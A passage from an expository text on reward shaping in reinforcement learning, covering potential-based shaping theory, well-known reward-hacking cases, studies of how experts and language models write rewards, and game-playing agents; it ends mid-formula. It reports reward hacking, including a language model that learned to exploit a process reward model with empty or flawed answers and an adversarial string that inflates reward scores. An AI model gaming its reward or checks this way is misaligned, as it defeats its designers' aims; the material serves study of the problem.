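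When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, so even in theory a poor potential can do lasting harm. In their test game, one agent either takes a safe route worth 9 or leads both into a situation worth 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, pairs of agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%. Agents given the mismatching potential took the safe route,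 which is also an equilibrium, but a bonus for mismatching that was not potential-based led them to mismatch.

### The potential of a half-written email

Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function V* as an especially good potential. On the line, V* is 0.81 at state 2, 0.9 at state 3 and 1 at state 4. With Φ = V*, every step right, including the last, brings a total reward of exactly 0, and every step left brings a negative one. The agent can therefore pick the best action from the next reward alone, without looking further ahead.

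V* describes how well an agent can do from each state if it acts perfectly, so anyone who can write it down and knows where each action leads has already solved the problem. In practice, designers approximate it. In one of the original experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent crossed a grid where its moves succeeded 80% of the time. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, a reasonable guess at how many steps remained. When the agent also had to collect flags in a fixed order, the potential depended on how many it had already collected. Both guesses rely on knowing where the goal is, which direction leads there and which intermediate steps count.

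When an agent writes an email, the state includes the draft so far, so the potential must assign a number to every unfinished draft. The rule allows this, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies it to potentials that depend on an agent's whole history of interaction, as long as the potential is bounded, has the same discount as the return and has a final value of zero.

Ignoring discounting, V* of a draft is the chance that Ana accepts the email if an ideal writer finishes it. "Hi Ana, Fri" scores close to 1. So does "Hi Ana, Saturday at", because a good writer could continue with "ten would have been my choice, but Friday works too". A draft that opens with an insult scores much lower, and one that runs out of room before answering her questions scores 0. With this potential, the agent loses points as soon as it types a word that an ideal writer could not recover from. This is close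 to the case in the previous section where Ana reports after each token whether the reply is right so far, which cut the search to at most a million guesses.

Computing such a potential requires determining whether any given fragment can still be completed into a useful and polite email. That takes knowledge of grammar, Ana's calendar and how people repair an awkward opening, which is most of what the agent was meant to learn. A potential that counts English words is easy to write, and by the theorem it can't change which email is best, but it stops helping once the agent can produce words.

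### Shaping as a first guess

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action a in each state s. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners of this kind. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. When the shaped learner earns r and moves to s′, it corrects its estimate in proportion to

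r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The other learner has no shaping reward, but its estimates for s′ and s already contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so its correction comes to the same number. If both learners have the same experiences, their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so a learner that chooses by comparing actions will behave identically in either case.

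A potential is therefore an initial guess at each state's value, which later experience corrects. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can make learning hopelessly slow even though it leaves the goal unchanged. He bases this on Koenig and Simmons, who had shown that starting estimates can decide whether a learner needs polynomial or exponential time to find a goal. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for exact equivalence unrealistically strict. They require the same sequence of experiences, and the proof concerns a table of estimates rather than a neural network. According to Müller and Kudenko, the equivalence also fails for potentials that change during training, although those still preserve the optimal policy.

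Even the ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's other starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent Φ = V* on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. The shaped reward is 0 for a correct move and slightly less for a wrong one. If the estimates start at 1, every action returns less than estimated, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. If they start at −1, any action returns more than estimated, so the agent sticks with whichever it happened to try early on.

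Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of an attempt, which preserves the preferences between states but raises or lowers all the intermediate rewards. They tested it on mountain car, with the car's speed as the potential. Of the versions they tried, only the unshifted potential and one that cancelled the penalty of −1 per step solved the task reliably, and the second produced the best policies. Using speed was a guess by people who already knew how to solve the task. It is an imperfect guide, because the car must also slow down to change direction, but it was good enough.

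A constant can't fix every case. On a longer version of the line with Φ(s) = s, a step right from state s gives a shaping reward of 0.9 − 0.1s. Beyond state 9 this is negative, so the agent loses points for moving towards the goal, although it would lose more by moving away. Müller and Kudenko show that any smooth potential will give some small improvements a reward with the wrong sign.

### When a hint reduces the search

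None of this says how much experience a good hint can save. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, gave an answer for a learner that explores systematically. They did not add a potential-based reward. Instead, their algorithm takes a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function and uses it to direct exploration. The estimate may be wrong, but it must not be too pessimistic:

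V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s)

for every state s and some known factor β of at least 1.

The algorithm is optimistic, meaning it treats an action as good until experience rules it out. Without a hint, it has to value an unexplored state at the highest return possible anywhere. With the hint, it can cap that value at βṼ(s). Once it has tried an action often enough to show that even the capped value falls short of what the best action offers, it stops choosing that action and no longer visits the states it could reach only that way. Gupta and colleagues proved that the amount of experience needed to learn depends mainly on the number of states that remain.

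They tested this in small mazes. In one, the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on the left, and the hint let it ignore most of the right half. The gain was much smaller in a maze with a single corridor from start to goal, because there was little to rule out. They made the hints by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the experiments show how well the algorithm tolerates errors in those values, but not how a designer would get approximate values in the first place.

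The condition is hard to meet for Ana's email. Suppose that V* is 1 for a good draft and β is 1.5. The hint must then give at least 2/3 to every draft that a good writer could still rescue, and less than 2/3 to any dead end it is supposed to eliminate. The exact scores hardly matter as long as they separate promising drafts from hopeless ones, but the hint must eliminate nearly all of the hopeless ones. If it ruled out 99.99% of the 2 × 10⁸⁹ possible 19-token drafts, 2 × 10⁸⁵ would remain.

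### Potentials in practice

Jeon and colleagues compared the two forms of shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a given speed in a given direction. They added three rewards, for staying upright, keeping the body at a set height and holding the leg joints in a regular position. One group of agents received these rewards directly at every step. Another received them in potential form, meaning only the changes in them, and a third received neither form. Each group had ten training runs.

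The potential form reached slightly higher returns slightly sooner, but its larger advantage was that it needed less careful tuning. When the designers varied the weight of each extra reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the agents with direct rewards often sacrificed running to collect them, especially the reward for staying upright. The agents with potentials performed much more consistently. With a target height of 0.60 metres, directly rewarded robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres and those with a potential at 0.639, so the potential influenced final behaviour less than the direct reward did.

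These results say little about sparse rewards, because the basic reward already scored the robot's speed at every step. The agents also learned more stably when the designers left γ out of the shaping term, which technically gives up the guarantee. With a discount of 0.99,

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01 Φ(s′)

so the robots received the correct potential-based reward plus a hundredth of the direct one.

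Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a task with a truly sparse reward. An agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a line of lava, seeing only a 7-by-7 patch of its surroundings. They chose their comparisons in advance and trained ten agents with each reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A naive bonus added points for any reduction in straight-line distance but never subtracted them when the distance grew.

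| Added reward | Final success rate | Agents that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 | 8% |

The naive bonus and the straight-line potential contained the same information about distance, so the difference between learning sometimes and never learning came from the form of the reward. But the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit over the sparse reward, because it ignored the lava and often pointed away from the gap. The shortest-path potential led the agents through the gap. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline in this test and clearer in a repeat with a 5-by-5 view. The researchers' program computed that potential by searching a full map that the agent never saw, so the program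 had to find the route before it could guide the agent.

The early deaths follow from the rule about endings. These potentials are negative until the attempt ends and then become zero, so stepping into lava brings a sudden rise. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line version gives a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole attempt the bonuses cancel and dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training reacts to the next reward. The shortest-path potential also failed in one setting. On an easier map with walls instead of lava and the smaller view, every unshaped agent learned, but three of the ten shaped agents went round in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected the small bonus that these potentials give for standing still, but reversing its sign did not stop agents from getting stuck.

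If designers can't write a good potential, a model might supply one. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a small vision-language model a short description of the goal and pairs of images from a simulated robot. They asked which image in each pair was closer to the goal and trained a potential on the answers. Agents learned faster than with the sparse reward alone on all seven tasks tested, which included opening a drawer and switching on a light, but the gain was slight on the two tasks where the model's answers were no better than chance. When the researchers used the same kind of answers directly as a reward, agents on three tasks got stuck with poor policies.

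They also replaced the model with a program whose error rate they could set. More accurate answers led to faster learning. When every answer was wrong, the potential drove the agents away from the goal at first, but they still learned the task. The theorem implies that a bad potential leaves the goal unchanged, but not that an agent will reach it in a reasonable time. Unlike the random typist, these agents could occasionally succeed through random exploration.

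A vision-language model learns from human images and text, so a potential function built from its answers counts as another source of information, not as a hand-designed reward.

The guarantee also applies only to the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. *medR* (2026), which concerns medical treatment, points out that the guarantee is useful only if the original reward already defines the ideal behaviour. Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and usually write heuristic rewards that may be biased. The rewards generated by a language model in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also had no guarantee, because nothing forced them into potential form. Without that form, even a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour is best, and one given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

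## How shaped rewards go wrong

The argument's fourth premise is that hand-written measures stop reflecting the goal when an agent optimises them. Most of the evidence consists of a few famous failures. These have several causes, though people tend to describe them together as if they had one, and a fix for one failure may not help with another.

### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. They eventually succeeded, but in early experiments the agent rode in circles. Accounts of the cause differ. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, attributes the circling to a bonus for staying balanced. In the more common account, the agent earned points for approaching the goal but lost none for moving away.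 Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe circling for progress points as a common loophole.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the agent earns a point for every metre it gets closer but loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points plus the reward for reaching it, and then the points stop. If the agent instead rides in a circle 50 metres across, it gets about 50 metres closer and then 50 metres further away, so each lap earns about 50 points. Without discounting, 20 laps earn about as much in bonuses as the whole journey, and the agent can keep circling for as long as time allows.

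Parr's second example is a robot soccer player that received a bonus for getting the ball. It learned to vibrate beside the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

Ng and colleagues traced well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that were not potential-based. The fix is to base the bonus on changes in a potential, which is a score assigned to each state. A robot that gains a bonus by touching the ball then loses it when it lets go.

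Other repairs are weaker. Rewarding only the first touch stops the vibration, but the robot may still chase a ball that a teammate could reach sooner. Parr mentions balancing the sizes of the rewards, but calls this tricky in practice. With no discounting and no time limit, any positive bonus, however small, outweighs a single goal if it is repeated enough times.

### Easier points and wrongly met subgoals

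OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

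This looks like the bicycle's circling but has a different cause. The points came from the game itself, not from a bonus added to help the agent learn, and OpenAI had assumed they would reflect progress in the race. Circling scored more than finishing the course normally could, so it was the better policy under that reward. Adding potential-based shaping would not have changed that ranking.

A reward for finishing the race would fix the ranking, but it would be sparse. OpenAI suggested using human demonstrations, adding a little human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It also warned that an agent using the last approach might learn from games with a small penalty for leaving the road, then wrongly treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes were higher. All three suggestions add information from outside the game's score, consistent with the argument's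 conclusion that such information is necessary.

A designer can also choose a sensible subgoal and measure it badly. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Such a task can be split into reaching, grasping and stacking, with a reward for each. In a 2020 post on such failures, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind recount that the agent earned a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. Stacking the brick raises that face, but so does turning the brick upside down on the table, and the agent did that instead of stacking it.

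The designer could add another condition, such as requiring the brick to be upright, but each new condition excludes the wrong solutions the designer has thought of and may leave others. The rule about not touching the brick already looks like such a condition, presumably added to stop the arm from holding the brick in the air. In the email case, a point for the word "Friday" is meant to encourage an answer to Ana's question, but "I haven't thought about Friday" earns it too.

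### Bonuses that delay the end and penalties that prevent a start

If an agent earns a bonus b at every step until it reaches a goal worth G, it has a reason not to arrive. Staying out forever is worth

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

so an agent standing next to the goal should finish only if G is larger than this. With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1, any bonus above 0.01 per step makes finishing the worse choice.

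*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, these rewards can add up to a discounted total of 2, while the environment's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts.

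Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that even adding the same constant to every reward is safe only if all attempts from a given state have the same length. A reward of −1 per step until the goal makes the agent minimise its travel time. Adding 2 per step turns −1 into 1, so the agent earns the most reward by never reaching the goal.

Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid the task altogether. Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for reaching its destination, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A beginner that crashes on half its drives and completes the rest averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20 per drive, so it learns to stay parked and stops gathering the experience that would make it safer. Driving well would earn more, but the agent is stuck at a local optimum, a policy that small changes only make worse.

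Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The second method resembles Christiano's fading hints. In this example, driving and staying parked earn a beginner the same average reward when the crash penalty is 10. If the penalty rises faster than the agent's driving improves, the agent goes back to staying parked.

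### Shaping that fails when the environment changes

A bonus can be harmless during training and harmful afterwards. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that a program infers from demonstrations. Such a program can't tell the original reward from a version with a potential added, because both lead to the same best behaviour. If it stores the reward by state and action, it may learn

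r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. The potential now depends on where each action used to lead. If the environment changes, the stored bonus no longer matches the agent's actual movements.

On the earlier line of states from 0 to 5, with γ = 0.9, Φ(s) = s and Φ(5) = 0, pressing "right" in state 2 earns a stored bonus of 0.7. Suppose someone swaps the two buttons, so that "right" moves the agent left, but the stored bonuses stay the same. An agent that starts in state 2 and keeps pressing "right" moves to state 0 and stays there, collecting 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 8.71. Going to the goal with the "left" button gives −2.42, including the reward of 1 for arriving. If the bonus were calculated from the states the agent actually visited, going to the goal would still be best.

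Fu and colleagues tested this in a small maze where the agent had to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right afterwards. Rewards that depended on both state and action encouraged the old, now-blocked route. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A reward that depended only on the state let the robot learn to crawl forward on its hind legs and score 130. The other methods they report for this test scored below zero.

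"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a reward must depend on the state alone to give the right behaviour under every possible change in the environment's dynamics. But a state-only reward can't penalize an action itself, such as burning fuel. Training a damaged robot on the true reward gave a score of 316, more than twice the score from the learned state-only reward. On a standard running task where the dynamics didn't change, the learned state-only reward led to a score of 892, compared with 1,840 for a learned reward that could also depend on actions.

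### What a potential would have prevented

The shaping theorem concerns only which policy is best, so it covers some of these failures and not others.

| Failure | Example | Would a potential prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable bonus | Bicycle, soccer robot | Yes, because gains and losses cancel |
| Bonus for every step | Agent walking in circles | Yes, because the total no longer grows with time |
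| Badly measured subgoal | Flipped Lego brick | It can't make flipping the best policy, but may still mislead a beginner |
| Wrong original reward | CoastRunners boat | No |
| Penalty that stops a beginner from trying | Parked car | Not reliably, because the best policy was never the problem |
| Bonus stored by action | Changed maze, damaged robot | Only if the bonus follows the states actually visited |

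The Lego entry assumes a separate reward for a finished stack. If the brick's height is the only reward, the theorem has no better goal to preserve.

Bonuses without the guarantee can still work. Jeon and colleagues note that most successful robot learning has relied on such direct bonuses. The cases above therefore support only the weaker reading of the fourth premise, that hand-written measures tend to fail. Whether they fail in a given project depends a good deal on the designer.

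### How experts design rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 clearly used reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

The reviewers tried to reconstruct the whole reward function for ten of the papers. Only one paper had described its problem fully, so they wrote to the other papers' authors. Eight of the ten papers used shaping. Only two of the eight acknowledged using it, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

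The reviewers then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crashing car the higher total. In Knox's example, four steps of progress at 1 point each and a crash at −1 add up to 3, while staying parked earns 0.

A second test measured how much risk each reward tolerates. With the earlier values of 10, 0 and −50, driving and parking are equally good when the chance p of a safe arrival satisfies

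10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. The same numbers that keep a beginner parked would approve of a driver far too dangerous for any road. None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for such drivers.

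These tests show what the rewards favour, not how the trained cars drove. They also leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. Knox and colleagues saw no loophole as blatant as the circling bicycle. They suspected that designers had found and removed such loopholes by trial and error, since all eight teams that described their process had worked that way. But subtler faults remained. In the racing game, the car kept to the middle of the track even when that was not the best line, because it was rewarded for doing so. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers still gave too little attention to reward design.

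Trial and error is common elsewhere too. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Designers who do this risk tuning the reward to one learning algorithm, and it may then work less well with others.

Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers varied the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. Some functions worked well in one setting and badly in another, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated between settings.

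They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could. Sixty-eight percent of the experts overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Many treated the reward as a grade for how good each situation was, although the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time.

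Invented numbers show how reasonable grades can add up to the wrong behaviour. Suppose an expert gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being fed. The order is right, and the 0.5 encourages the agent to drink. But if food and water are ten moves apart, the agent can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, then needs about ten steps to reach the water and ten more to return. Its average reward is

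(10 × 1 + 10 × (−1) + 10 × 0.5)/30 ≈ 0.17

and it gets worse if thirst returns on the way to the food. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages at least 0.35 and never eats. If the expert had instead added the encouragement to drink as a potential on top of the true score, this could not have become the best policy. Potential form would not have prevented overfitting, though, because how much a potential helps also depends on the learner's settings and starting estimates.

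The study used a toy task, so its percentages may not carry over to larger projects. But a toy task should also be the easiest place to see what a reward implies. The experts' rewards were often poor descriptions of the task, which fits Hadfield-Menell et al.'s proposal to treat a written reward as evidence about the designer's wishes. Designers can also check rewards before using them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ordering of outcomes matches a person's preferences. The measure depends on the person reporting those preferences accurately.

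### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write reward code. The main experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which read a task description and wrote a short program that scored each step. A separate agent then learned from those scores, with ten training runs per condition. In one version, the agent trained on the model's first draft. In another, the model could revise its draft up to three times after seeing the results of short trial runs. The table gives final success rates on four of the nine grid-world tasks.

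| Task | No shaping | Written by people | Model's first draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal in an 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Four connected rooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The first row is good evidence against a strong reading of the fourth premise. With a hand-designed reward, the agent always solved a task that had been almost hopeless. The designers knew that the key and the door were necessary, and the program could detect both. On the last two tasks, the agent already succeeded fairly often without shaping, and none of the added rewards raised its average.

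First drafts produced erratic results, with success rates in the 8-by-8 grid having a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across runs. To find out why, the researchers trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%. The two most common faults were too many small bonuses, as with the agent that walked in circles, and misunderstandings of the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

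Between drafts, an automatic check warned the model about reward hacking if the average reward was high but the success rate was low. This check was itself hand-written, and it failed when the researchers tried the method on simulated running robots, which have no pass-or-fail goal. The program recorded a success rate of zero every time, so the check raised an alarm in every round and the model removed bonuses that had been working.

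It is also unclear how much the specific warnings helped. Without guidance on common faults, revision reached 68.6% success in the 8-by-8 grid and 11.5% in the corridor. With a general list of faults but no specific diagnosis, it reached 87.6% and 70.7%. In another test, Haiku and two larger models received full instructions and the list from the start. Claude Opus 5's first drafts then succeeded 91.1% and 84.2% of the time. Revision raised both figures to 99.9%, but none of the six comparisons across models and tasks was statistically significant after correction.

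Although the models produced ordinary reward code, much of the knowledge about keys and doors came from their training text. The method also needs a quick and reliable way to check success. Each trial run used 500 attempts, so for the email task Ana would have to judge 500 replies before every revision.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

When a language model solves a maths problem, the reward for its final answer is often sparse. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps. These scores usually come from a second model trained to judge reasoning, so the fourth premise, which is about hand-written measures, doesn't strictly cover them. But they serve the same purpose as a shaping bonus, and an agent can exploit them too.

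In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its only reward came from a process reward model. With Skywork as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero and the trained model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

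The way the researchers turned step scores into a reward partly explains this. The Qwen model identifies the first mistake, so they used the score of a solution's worst step as its reward. This rewarded solutions that made no mathematical claims, because they contained no mistakes. The Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success, and they used its estimate after the final step as the reward. This removed the incentive to avoid making claims, but the trained model learned to write elaborate, flawed arguments.

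To see how much of Skywork's reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so wording accounted for

(0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%

of the gain. The rest survived rewording, but with so few correct answers it can't have been mostly sound reasoning.

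Tests without training had given little warning of this. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from larger Skywork and Qwen models usually changed by less than 0.1. They also searched for text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, while the same kind of search failed to raise Qwen's. Yet Qwen was the one that reinforcement learning defeated within 100 steps, so resistance to this search did not predict resistance to exploitation during training.

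Using the step scores as a potential, with the final potential set to zero, would prevent the empty sentence from becoming the best answer. But for the reason given earlier, the scores would then not help a method that compares the totals of whole attempts. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process scores with a check of the final answer. That check helps only when some attempts are correct. Even if a 4% success rate were spread evenly over all the problems, about 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. In those groups, the process scores alone would determine which attempts the model learned from.

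## Game-playing agents that overcame sparse rewards

Games provide the best evidence against the argument that sparse, hand-designed rewards are poorly suited to producing human-like competence. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program, with a reward that arrived only at the end of each game. OpenAI Five beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 with a reward that its programmers had written by hand.

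### AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its only reward was the result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It started with random moves. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games or advice about strategy.

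AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent was always exactly as good as it was and improved whenever it did, so every decisive game had a winner and a loser to compare, however badly both had played. This made the reward dense throughout training. Against Stockfish, a champion chess program, the same reward would have been hopelessly sparse, because a beginner making random moves would have lost every game and learned nothing from the results.

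A search procedure then turned the result of each game into lessons about individual moves. For any position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before choosing a move, the program uses the rules to look ahead along many possible lines of play, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

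l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term corrects the predicted result, the second pulls the network's choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The second term works like supervised learning, because it gives the network a target for every position instead of one score for the whole game.

AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train its network. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program.

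According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi about 10⁷¹, so the number of possibilities alone can't explain why a good email is so hard to find. It helps that even random chess players sometimes reach checkmate, and that a program can tell who won. The textbook also notes that nobody had found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn the game from records of human play and later from self-play. A plain win-or-loss reward worked better than hand-written knowledge had.

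### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. It has no opponent to supply easy wins, and the player must make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. The first deep Q-networks combined Q-learning with a neural network that takes the screen as input, and they explored by taking occasional random actions. They reached superhuman scores on other Atari games but made almost no progress on this one. Search alone also failed. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that a classical version of AlphaZero's tree search scored 0 because the game has too many states to explore.

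Novelty bonuses made the first real progress. As Forbes and colleagues explain, one kind estimates how often the agent has seen similar states and gives a larger bonus for rare ones. Another, random network distillation, trains a network to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens. The best of these methods averaged about 11,500 points, more than twice the average human score. But such bonuses can distract an agent. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict got stuck watching a screen of random images.

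Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started their agent's attempts from states in a recording of one successful game, at first close to the end and later further back. They trained the agent on the game's own score rather than on copying the recorded actions, and it reached 74,500 points.

On the two-button lock, an agent trained this way would need to find only one new button at each stage, so the number of presses would grow with the square of the lock's length instead of exponentially. Salimans and Chen found the same scaling in their toy problem.

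Go-Explore removed the need for a demonstration. In the later paper *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier agents forgot how to reach promising places, or failed to get back to them because they kept trying random actions on the way. Go-Explore instead picks a state it has saved, restores the game to that point, takes random actions from there, and saves any state that looks new. To check whether a state is new, it shrinks the screen image until similar scenes become identical.

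This produces a list of actions that works only if the game responds the same way every time. The researchers therefore used the best lists as demonstrations to train a policy with a version of Salimans and Chen's method, adding random disturbances so that the policy learned to cope with them.

| Method | Extra help | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average human player | | 4,753 |
| Best novelty bonuses | None | About 11,500 |
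| Salimans and Chen | One demonstration and resets | 74,500 (best score) |
| Go-Explore | Resets | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore | Resets, plus the agent's room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The last score is higher than the human world record of 1.2 million. The large gap between the last two rows comes from telling the program which features of the game matter for exploration, which a person who has played the game can easily do.

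Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. In a billion frames, neither a standard policy gradient method nor an agent with a novelty bonus ever earned a reward, even though the second agent used the same hand-made description of the state as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found solutions for every shelf in a fiftieth as many frames, and the policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials. The novelty bonus already directed the agent towards new states, so the comparison suggests that much of the gain came from Go-Explore's ability to return to them.

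Restoring a saved state is possible only in a simulator. The researchers also built a version that trains a policy to return to a chosen state, so restoring saved states is very convenient but not strictly necessary.

### OpenAI Five's hand-written reward

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five players. A team wins by destroying a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which an agent makes about 20,000 decisions, each with thousands of possible actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents called OpenAI Five to play it.

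The developers wrote the reward at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. Winning earned 5 points. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold it collected. Killing an enemy hero had a weight of −0.6. A kill also brings gold and experience, which had their own rewards, and the negative weight kept the total reward for a kill from getting too large.

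Some of these numbers could have led the agents astray. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6 points, more than winning. However, the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^{T/10}

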